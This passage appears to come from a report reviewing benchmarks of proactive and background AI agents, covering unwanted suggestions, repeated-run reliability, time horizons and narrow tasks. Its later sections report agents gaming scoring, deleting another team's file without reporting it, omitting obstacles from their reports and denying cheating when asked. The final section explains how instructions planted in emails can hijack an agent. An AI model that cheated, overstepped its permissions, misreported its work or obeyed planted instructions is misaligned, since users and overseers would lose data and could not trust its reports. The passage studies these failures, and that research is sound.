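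GPT-4o met 98% of needs (its recall), but only 48% of its suggestions were wanted (its precision). These scores imply that it made a suggestion at about 216 of the 233 events. The smaller GPT-4o-mini offered a quick-start guide to someone who had only opened a code editor. Claude 3 Sonnet offered help too rarely, meeting only 27% of needs, yet most of its suggestions were also unwanted. Lu and colleagues trained two small open models on 6,790 simulated events. One of them, a version of Qwen2-7B, reached an F1 of 66%, the highest of any model that offered one suggestion at a time, but half of its suggestions were unwanted.

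Making an agent quieter also made it miss more chances to help. When GPT-4o could revise each suggestion after feedback from the judging model, its precision rose to 55%, but its recall fell to 57%. Letting it offer up to three suggestions at once cut the unwanted share from 52% to 36%. That gain is partly an effect of the scoring, which counts a set of three as a success if the user would accept any one of them, even though the user still has to read the other two.

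*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies when people needed help by when they turned to an AI chatbot, rather than by annotators' guesses about what someone else wanted. Volunteers, mostly students, let software take a screenshot every second during more than 500 hours of work. The recordings contain 28,528 events, of which 7,222 involved a chatbot. A model had to judge from the preceding five minutes whether the user needed help and with what.

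DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate model, at 64%. The published figures imply that the user needed help at half of the test moments, so random guessing would be 50% accurate and an agent that always spoke would have an F1 of 67%. The best F1 from prompting alone was 71%. The figures also imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 spoke at 52% of the moments when the user didn't need help, and Qwen3-VL-Plus at 91%.

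Only a quarter of the recorded events involved a chatbot. If needs were that rare, about a third of DeepSeek-V3.2's interventions would be right. This estimate is probably too low, because Tang and colleagues chose quiet moments that resembled moments of need, and ordinary quiet moments should be easier to recognize. Their definition of need is also debatable. It treats users who were about to open a chatbot as needing help, though some might have resented an interruption. It also treats users who struggled on alone as needing nothing, when they might have welcomed help.

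Training the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B on 741 real examples raised its accuracy from 57% to 74%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62%. The model trained on real examples still spoke at about 47% of quiet moments.

### Finding a problem nobody mentioned

In both of those tests, the agent could see what the user was doing at that moment. A background agent often has to find the need among old emails and documents. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE, a benchmark that tests this with 1,000 cases about simulated office workers. Each case has about 79 emails, calendar entries and documents, roughly 108,000 tokens in all. They contain one problem, and only one of the agent's about 25 possible actions solves it.

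In the published example, a finance adviser needs a data file for a report due at a Monday meeting. A supplier has sent the file in a format the adviser can't use, and the IT department hasn't answered a three-day-old request to convert it. No single document describes the whole problem.

PROBE scores three stages separately. GPT-5 found 59% of the relevant documents, then scored 0.42 out of 1 for identifying the problem and 0.40 for choosing the right action with the right details. Claude Opus 4.1 found 41% of the documents but scored about the same on the other two stages, 0.43 and 0.40. No open model scored above 0.19 for choosing the action.

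According to Pasternak and colleagues, the main difficulty was finding the root cause. When a model misidentified the problem, it got the cause wrong in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, and the person involved wrong in 47% to 78%. When the diagnosis was correct, only about a tenth of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong kind of action. More often, the model chose the right action but left out necessary details.

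These models read every document at once. Three agent programs that had to search for the documents scored 0.11 or less for the action. They ran on GPT-5-mini, which did about as well as GPT-5 when it could read everything, so the search seems to have caused most of the drop in score. A real mailbox is usually too large to reread on every run, so telling the agent where to look, as a constrained task does, should help a great deal, although Pasternak and colleagues did not test that.

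Every PROBE case contains a problem, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent reports problems where there are none. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), which tests chat, has the same limitation. Its 198 simulated conversations contain 624 points where a good reply would go beyond the request. In one conversation, a user who has finished planning an event mentions loading the car the next day. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the equipment needed first comes out first, whereas a reply that only wishes the user well fails.

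While a task was under way, the strongest of the 16 models did well, but small ones often failed. Qwen3.5-397B passed 73% of the points that depended on a single detail, and GPT-5.5 passed 75% of those that required combining several. After the user said the task was done, GPT-5.5 passed only 37%, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. Most failures were polite closing remarks or repetitions of finished work. Kimi-K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5.5 on coding and mathematics tests but passed just 7% of the points at this stage, so general ability does not reliably predict this kind of help.

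Harfi and colleagues then showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria for each reply. People preferred the resulting replies to its normal ones in 80% of comparisons, excluding ties. This suggests that models can produce such help but usually don't. It doesn't show that a general instruction to "be proactive" would work, because the criteria described what a good addition would be in each case.

### Asking while the user is still there

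An agent can also act wrongly because it never learned what the user prefers. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) created 20 simulated users with 284 preferences that the users never volunteered. The agent first did ordinary tasks for each user and could ask questions. Then the user went offline, and the agent did tasks whose right answer depended on those preferences. In the paper's example, a user avoids crowded or loud events, and an agent that never asked accepts an invitation to one.

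Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, handled 15% to 24% of the offline tasks correctly. When the researchers supplied the relevant preference, they handled 82.5% to 96.7% correctly. Telling the models they could ask about lasting preferences raised scores by at most 12 points. Requiring a question in every session did no better. Seven of the eight models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions were about a hidden preference.

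The starting scores were low partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that an agent usually got wrong without knowing the preference, so the result does not mean that agents act against four out of five of a real user's wishes. The improvement once the models knew the preference is more informative, and it suggests that users should put important preferences in the standing instruction rather than wait for the agent to ask. However, the models received only the one preference that mattered for each task, and they might do worse with a long list.

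### One test item from start to finish

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, simulated a week or more of a user's life, so that what an agent does on Monday can change what happens on Friday. Their test environment, Proactivity-Gym, has ten scenarios of 7 to 10 simulated days, with 124 tasks in total. It scores agents on three objectives:

- Task capability means finding the right needs and doing the work correctly.
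- Temporal allocation means doing each piece of work when time and computing power allow, and in time for the user to benefit.
- Trust is the user's willingness to rely on the agent. The main measure is whether the agent goes exactly as far as the user allows, which may mean preparing material, suggesting an action or carrying it out.

Each scenario has three versions of the user. The Reviewer wants to approve changes, the Planner lets the agent prepare things, and the Operator delegates certain actions entirely.

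In one scenario, Jordan is shopping for a computer monitor and asks on Monday evening whether a particular model really costs £150. "Yes" would answer the question, but to score well the agent must also check that the monitor fits Jordan's desk and works with the laptop, find out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable, and schedule a stock check for the next morning.

On Tuesday the agent runs that check. Jordan has 20 minutes for a phone session, but reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, while Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days, so the agent should handle the purchase now and move the warranty discussion to Sunday. If it handles the purchase and never mentions the warranty, it scores zero for temporal allocation.

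How far the agent may go depends on the version of Jordan. The agent needs the Reviewer's approval to save a purchase plan or place the order. For the Planner, it can save the plan but needs approval to place the order. The Operator has already authorized the £160 purchase. The agent loses the trust mark if it buys without asking the Reviewer or asks the Operator again.

On Friday Jordan uploads photos of the delivery. They show the wrong cable, and a replacement would arrive too late for Jordan's class on Saturday. The agent should prepare a request for a free replacement, ask before submitting it, and explain that Jordan's spare cable will work for the class. It should not return the whole order, because the monitor is fine.

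On Sunday the shop cuts the monitor's price to £135. If Jordan paid on Tuesday, the agent should prepare a £15 refund claim and ask for approval, much like the agent in OpenAI's television example. If Jordan never bought the monitor, the agent should only mention the new total of £145.

Oh and colleagues also included cases in which an opportunity has passed or the user has already solved the problem. An agent earns full credit for doing nothing only if it looked up the evidence that nothing was needed, so it can't earn full credit by simply failing to notice the situation. These cases count toward the task capability score, so that score can't be used to tell how often an agent acted when it should have held back. The scoring also leaves out tasks that an agent never reached. For example, an agent that fails to place the order on Tuesday never has to deal with the wrong cable on Friday.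 Different agents' averages therefore come from somewhat different tasks.

### How 23 combinations of model and program scored

Oh and colleagues tested nine models, each in up to three harnesses (the programs that run a model's loop). The harnesses were OpenClaw and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers ran each of the 23 combinations 90 times, with extended reasoning switched off. The table shows a selection.

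| Model and harness | Task capability (0–100) | Temporal allocation | Went as far as the user allowed | Trust, rated by models (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67 | 62% | 50% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 63 | 41% | 54% | 4.35 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57 | 26% | 52% | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 57 | 19% | 50% | 3.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 45 | 7% | 47% | 3.52 |
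| Qwen 3.5 2B, OpenClaw | 22 | 0% | 40% | 1.54 |

Changing the harness from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised Claude Opus 5's temporal allocation score by 21 points, so a result for one product is weak evidence of how the same model will perform in another.

Agents scored low on temporal allocation mostly because they didn't say they were postponing the other task. On average, they attended to the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. An agent with a low score may therefore have prioritized correctly. The omission still matters in a background agent because a user who is away can't tell whether the agent postponed a task or forgot it.

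Strong models were barely better than weak ones at going as far as the user allowed. Scores on this measure ranged from 36% to 54% across the 23 combinations, while task capability scores ranged from 14 to 67. Maximum reasoning effort raised GPT 5.6 Sol's task capability in Codex from 50 to 59, but raised its score on this measure only from 51% to 54%.

Agents often did too little. When the user had delegated an action, they ended the task without making a valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 did so in 46%. They were more likely to match the wishes of users who wanted to review everything than of users who had delegated. This caution does little harm to a user who requires approval for everything, but it may cause one who has authorized the £160 purchase to miss the noon deadline.

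### Needless questions and unauthorized actions

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 students and professionals, all familiar with language models, to read simulated scenarios and imagine being the user. In some comparisons, one agent did complete work but ignored the user's wishes about approval, while the other followed those wishes but left something out. When the user had required approval, participants preferred the incomplete agent that asked first in 68% of comparisons. When the user had delegated the action, they preferred the incomplete agent that went ahead without asking in only 15%.

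Participants forgave a needless question much more readily than an unauthorized action. This is evidence for requiring approval when the user's wishes are unclear, but only if questions are rare. Participants read about approval requests rather than answering a stream of them, so the study could not detect approval fatigue.

Unauthorized actions reduced trust even when they did no harm. Participants read four week-long logs in which every outcome was correct and rated their trust on a five-point scale. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent began to respect them again. Models used as judges were more lenient. They gave Claude Opus 5 more than 4 out of 5 for trust, although it went as far as the user allowed in only about half of its tasks.

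Participants in the study also preferred help that was done while they were away. They would accept correct help that competed with an ongoing task in only 27% of cases, but would accept overnight help in 98%, even if they had to correct it in the morning. The low figure is unsurprising because the immediate help used resources that the user needed for something more urgent. In a fairer comparison, where immediate help took only ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, 64% still preferred overnight help. These results support using a scheduled run with a morning digest, at least for work that can wait.

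### Who decides what counts as good help

Models do much of the judging in these benchmarks, and they can approve help that isn't needed. When Lu and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a judge, it accepted every needless suggestion that human annotators had rejected in a sample, so they trained their own judge. In Proactivity-Gym, two judging models ranked the 23 combinations almost identically, but one gave agents an average of 0.35 for completing the work and the other gave 0.18, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

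The size of a model's lead can depend on the judge. Harfi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the criteria and do the scoring, and GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 points on help after a finished task. On a smaller sample, the lead shrank to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and to 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem in their main score by having a program check whether the agent took the required action.

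Simulated users are another weak point. Tang and colleagues compared the timing of real people's requests to a chatbot with that of requests from a language model playing the user. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean requests come in tighter bursts, people scored 0.79 and the model 0.17. An agent tuned to simulated users may therefore learn the wrong timing. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) makes the simulation more realistic by letting the simulated user operate the apps, so the agent can observe actions as well as messages. In the older platform it extends, the simulated user could only give instructions. π-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, spreads its tasks over several sessions and scores whether an agent works out what the user has left unsaid. According to Oh and colleagues, it does not test temporal allocation or trust.

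People also disagree about the right intervention. Pasternak and colleagues gave three people shortened cases with the irrelevant documents removed and the evidence summarized. The three participants averaged 0.71 for identifying the problem and 0.67 for choosing the action, and one scored 0.46 for identification. Some of the agents' errors in PROBE may therefore be reasonable readings of the case. Views on unsolicited advice also vary between cultures, but Harfi and colleagues used only American personas writing in English.

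| Benchmark | Some of the strongest models tested | Can doing nothing be the right answer? | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | A model trained on human verdicts |
| Pasternak and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | No | An answer key and a model |
| Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max | Yes, at half of the moments | Recorded chatbot use |
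| Harfi and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | No | A model |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Needless questions don't lower the main score | A program |
| Oh and colleagues | GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 | Yes, in some tasks | Fixed rules and two models |

The newest models in the table are GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and their makers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5 scored 0.40 on hidden office problems in 2025. None of these papers reruns an earlier benchmark on newer models, so they don't show how much of that weakness remains.

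## Repeated-run tests: consistency, and narrow against open tasks

Suppose an agent does ten small jobs every weekday and gets 90% of them right on average. It might do nine of the jobs correctly every day and always fail the tenth, in which case the user can take that job back and rely on the agent for the rest. Or it might have a one-in-ten chance of failing any job on any day. The user then has to check all ten, and each job has only a 59% chance of going right every day from Monday to Friday.

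### Counting repeated attempts

Testers can tell these agents apart only by repeating tasks, and they score the repeats in two ways. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Success on one try | At least one success in 5 (pass@5) | Success in all 5 (pass^5) | Success in all 20 (pass^20) |
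|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% | 12.2% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95.1% | 81.8% |

For a morning digest, pass^k matters more than pass@k, because the reader gets one attempt a day and has no test that sorts good digests from bad ones. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works. An agent with 90% success on one try has about a one-in-eight chance of producing a month of 20 weekday digests without a bad one.

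The table assumes that all tasks are equally hard. When they aren't, testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and average the results. The agent that always fails the same job then has a pass^5 of 90%, while the erratic one has 59%. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeds in five of six runs scores 83% on a single try. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and 5 of them include only successes, so its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

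The measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has company rules to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

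The successor, τ²-bench, adds a telephone-support setting in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training such agents. A background agent faces the same difficulty with a shared calendar, because the user may move a meeting while the agent is rescheduling it.

### What changes from run to run

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks. One was τ-bench, where they kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The other was GAIA, whose 165 tasks for a general assistant involve browsing the web and handling files. The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with twelve metrics:

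- Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, take the same steps and cost the same.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

The models came out over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose substantially in that time, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

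Even the recent models had low outcome consistency, though the scale is harsh. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures only whether the outcomes match. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. But consistency makes a small model the better choice for a daily job only if it is consistently right.

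The researchers had turned off the models' usual random choice of words where the makers allow it. Results still varied, which the paper attributes to causes such as small rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. A user can therefore run the same instruction on the same inbox twice and get different digests.

Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. That may be harmless in a research task, but in scheduling, an agent that checks the calendar before confirming a meeting is much safer than one that confirms first, even if both make the same two tool calls.

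*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in a family need the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, in a single reply and without tools. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. Those five had an average 86% chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

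Most of that drop came from having to get four variants right, and little of it came from repetition. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers to the same question, the five best models still scored 94% to 98%. A morning digest is more like the test with variants, since the instruction stays the same but the inbox is different every day. A user who tests an agent by running it five times on Monday's mail will probably get too favorable a result.

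The variants were about equally hard on average, and failing one barely predicted failing another in the same family. When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family, it usually failed only one question, and different models often failed the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. A second model from another company may well make the same mistake as the first, so it is a weaker check than its average score suggests.

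Small differences on one try became large ones over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole families. The small model GPT-6 Luna got 75% of answers right but only 26% of families. When the models did little reasoning before each answer, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on families fell from 92% to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 68% to 35%. This is particularly relevant to background agents, because they run often and their operators may choose small models and low effort to save money. A choice that lowers the score by a few points on a single try can lower it by many more over a month.

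Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the questions are not a sample of everyday work. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families with text alone, the nine best models scored 83% to 97%, so summarizing email should go better than reading photographed receipts. The test also doesn't show that a person would be more consistent, because people answered only one question from each family, not 16 in a row. They got 91% right.

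### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons, introduced earlier with the half-life model, are the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone. A horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability, and METR publishes it for 50% and 80% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

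For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. If that ratio still held, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of nearly seven hours. That is far more than a digest needs, but an agent that did one task of that length every day would still fail about 73 times a year. The useful number for a background agent would be the 99% horizon, which is very uncertain, as discussed earlier under hazard rates.

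The human times used to calculate the horizons are also less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a horizon of 27 hours into 12 or 62.

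Another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs, without assuming the shape of that relationship in advance. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily, so it increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most jobs people would give a background agent fall in the 2-to-30-minute range. If office work behaves like METR's software tasks, cutting a half-hour job to three minutes may do little for its success rate. Any advantage of a constrained task would then have to come from something else, such as clearer goals or easier checks.

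Tests that use tasks with a clear pass or fail may make agents look more capable than they are. The futurist Ramez Naam compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimates that the benchmark horizon at 80% success is 33 times as long as the horizon for comparable models at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. For the strongest models available on September 1, his reconstruction gives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

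These ratios are shaky because Naam converted general benchmark scores into METR horizons instead of using METR's own measurements of the same models, and because real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as written. Even if the ratios are ten times too high, an agent's horizon on real work would still be a fraction of its horizon on a benchmark.

### Does a narrower task make an agent more reliable?

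Agents appear to be more reliable on narrow tasks. Their reliability improved on τ-bench, which has fixed rules and a small set of tools, but barely improved on the open-ended GAIA. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI handled 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding for the systems that run OpenAI's models. Checking training runs is the closest of the three to a background agent's usual work, and agents still failed about one check in five.

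Neither comparison isolates the effect of narrowness. τ-bench and GAIA also differ in subject, difficulty and scoring, and Rabanser and colleagues offer structure as only one possible explanation. OpenAI's three kinds of work differ in even more ways. Experiments that change one thing at a time show that some constraints help much more than others.

**A changing environment** barely reduced most models' accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and in separate runs they renamed fields and changed date formats. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning did more harm, though how much varied by model. A likely reason is that a failed call or an odd date appears in the text the model reads, so the model can retry or convert it, but nothing in the text shows that it has misread an instruction. The changes to the environment were mild, and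 didn't include the kind that usually makes a standing instruction out of date, such as a colleague leaving the company or a project quietly ending.

An agent's results can depend on how a request is worded. In a chat, the user words each request afresh, so good and bad phrasings average out. A standing instruction keeps the same wording for months, so a poor phrasing can affect every run. The fixed wording also makes testing practical, because the user can try two or three versions on last week's mail and keep the best.

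**Extra text and missing text** can both make a model less reliable. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, a slightly longer prompt made a small model fail more often at the same steps. In PROBE, the benchmark of hidden office problems, agents that had to search for documents did far worse than models that could read everything. A deadline check should therefore leave out newsletters, which can distract the model, and keep the whole thread with the landlord, even if it is long.

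**Fewer tools** limit the damage an agent can do, however badly it reasons. They should also make it better at its remaining work, especially if several of the tools removed did nearly the same thing as others, because every tool adds a description to the text the model reads and one more wrong choice it could make. This is inferred from how the agent's loop works, which doesn't show how large the effect is.

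**A fixed workflow** leaves fewer decisions to the model, so the model has fewer chances to make mistakes. In a freely planned digest, the model decides when to search, what to search for, which messages to open, how to summarize them and when to stop. In a fixed one, an ordinary program fetches every message since yesterday, gives the model the text to sort and summarize, and delivers the result. The program's steps can fail too, but they fail the same way every time, so a user who finds the fault can fix it permanently. A fair comparison of the two designs would use the same product for both, because in Proactivity-Gym, changing only the harness considerably changed a model's timing score.

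**Results that a program can check** probably matter most, because they help twice, first in training. Newsroom America explains in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can do the scoring. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. In METR's tests, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, although Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score.

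The other benefit comes during the run, when a failed check shows the agent its mistake, as it did for the software agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues. An agent filing receipts can catch errors this way if the amounts must add up to the bank statement. There is no such check for choosing the five most important emails, even though that is a short task with few tools.

"Narrow" therefore covers several properties, and a task can have some without the others. Summarizing one newsletter takes little input, but the result is hard to check. A monthly reconciliation of three accounts reads a lot of data, but a single total shows whether the accounts balance. On this evidence, the reconciliation is better suited to running unattended, provided the agent can't move money.

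### What a narrow task gives up

Better models have weakened the case for constraints. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the share of families with 16 correct answers rose from 50% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% with Fable 5.2, and from 83% with GPT-6 Astra to 92% with GPT-6.2 Astra. On the families about mathematics and following exact procedures, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction and succeed at complex tasks more often than before. If a user restricted an agent a year ago because its model kept failing, the restriction may still limit the agent but no longer help much.

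Still, "well-defined" and "under human direction" are themselves constraints. The slow progress on GAIA is also a reason not to assume that a more accurate model will be equally dependable at open-ended work, although that study's newest models are older than those Kelly and colleagues tested.

Rigid workflows also break on unusual inputs. A workflow that files every PDF attachment from a list of shops will miss a receipt in the body of an email, and it will file a recall notice as a purchase. A model that plans its own steps might catch both errors. It can also keep working when a tool fails or a format changes, while a simple script may stop at the first date it can't read.

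Models can be rigid too. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of reading the detail that had changed. An agent handling an inbox could make a similar mistake with a monthly statement that has never needed a reply but this month asks for new bank details. A workflow that passes unfamiliar messages to the user would protect against both kinds of error, if it can recognize those messages.

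The most serious objection is that an agent with little access doesn't know enough to judge well. In the study by Wu and colleagues, agents failed most offline tasks until the researchers supplied one missing preference. An agent that sees only the calendar will accept a Thursday dinner that an email has already ruled out. Making the agent more consistent doesn't help, because it will accept the dinner every time.

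The objection is a much stronger argument against limiting what an agent can read than against limiting what it can do. An agent that can read the user's calendar, inbox and notes but can only write drafts keeps most of the context and avoids most of the damage. Some risk remains, because every extra source is another place where a stranger can leave instructions for the agent, and the user may send a draft containing private information without reading it closely.

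### Do agents describe their own work accurately?

The user of a background agent usually learns what happened from the agent's own report. The same model writes that report, and the basic loop doesn't check it against the tool calls the program carried out. If one of three mailboxes fails to load, the agent may summarize the other two and never mention the third.

OpenAI reported this kind of omission when it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A digest user can likewise require the agent to list every source it could not open, though the model may not always comply.

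Some agents also cheat, and the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

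The table sets these results beside the scores from *Humanity's First Exam*.

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times in a row across a family | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

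GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are almost equally consistent, yet Neon cheated about seven times as often. Claude Fable 5.2 is less consistent than Neon and cheated half as often. A user can learn little from a model's consistency score about whether it will do the job honestly. Gray Swan's rates are better evidence of how models compare than of how often one would cheat on a morning digest, because its scenarios offer an opportunity to cheat and most morning digests don't.

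Asking an agent afterward what it did is a weak safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. A list of known cases can't show how common such behavior is, and it leaves out any cases that agents successfully concealed.

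Most inaccurate reports are probably plain mistakes. Kelly and colleagues looked at 132 cases in which models, mostly small ones, made mistakes while following a simple text procedure. In 42 cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A user who reads only the last line of such a reply would miss the correct result a few lines above it.

Users could check the results an agent expresses doubt about, but models differ in how often they express it. When their answers were wrong, Anthropic's models hedged 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. A second AI judge put these figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. Nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right, so Anthropic's models may just hedge more in general.

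Rabanser and colleagues tested confidence more fully by having agents rate their chance of success after each task. They distinguish calibration, which means that an agent succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%, from discrimination, which means that it gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and rates every one at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for choosing which results to check.

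Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. A rule such as "ask me whenever you are less than 90% sure" is therefore better supported for structured jobs than for open-ended ones, where the agent's confidence rating is a poor guide to which runs went wrong.

A record that the program writes is more dependable than any of these reports, because the program handles every tool call and can detect which ones failed. A line under the digest such as "41 of 41 messages read, 2 drafts saved, 0 sent" takes almost no effort to produce and doesn't pass through the model. It would reveal the missing mailbox immediately. It can't show that the agent read the landlord's message but left out the deadline, so the user still has to compare a digest with the inbox occasionally.

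## Attack tests: when an incoming email gives the agent orders

The tests covered so far measure the mistakes an agent makes by itself. An email agent also reads text from anyone who knows the user's address, and some of those people may want to misuse the agent.

### Why a model may obey a stranger's email

Prompt injection is possible because the digest program puts strangers' emails in the same text as the user's standing instruction. The program can label the user's words and the strangers', and AI companies train their models to respect such labels, but a model may still follow an instruction in an email. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are vulnerable because they follow instructions in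 ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful.

The user doesn't have to open the stranger's message for the attack to work, because the agent reads it during the scheduled seven o'clock run, which nobody is watching.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Researchers test many defenses on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as counting today's appointments, and plants an attacker's instruction in the material the agent reads. The benchmark combines 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals into 629 test cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026).

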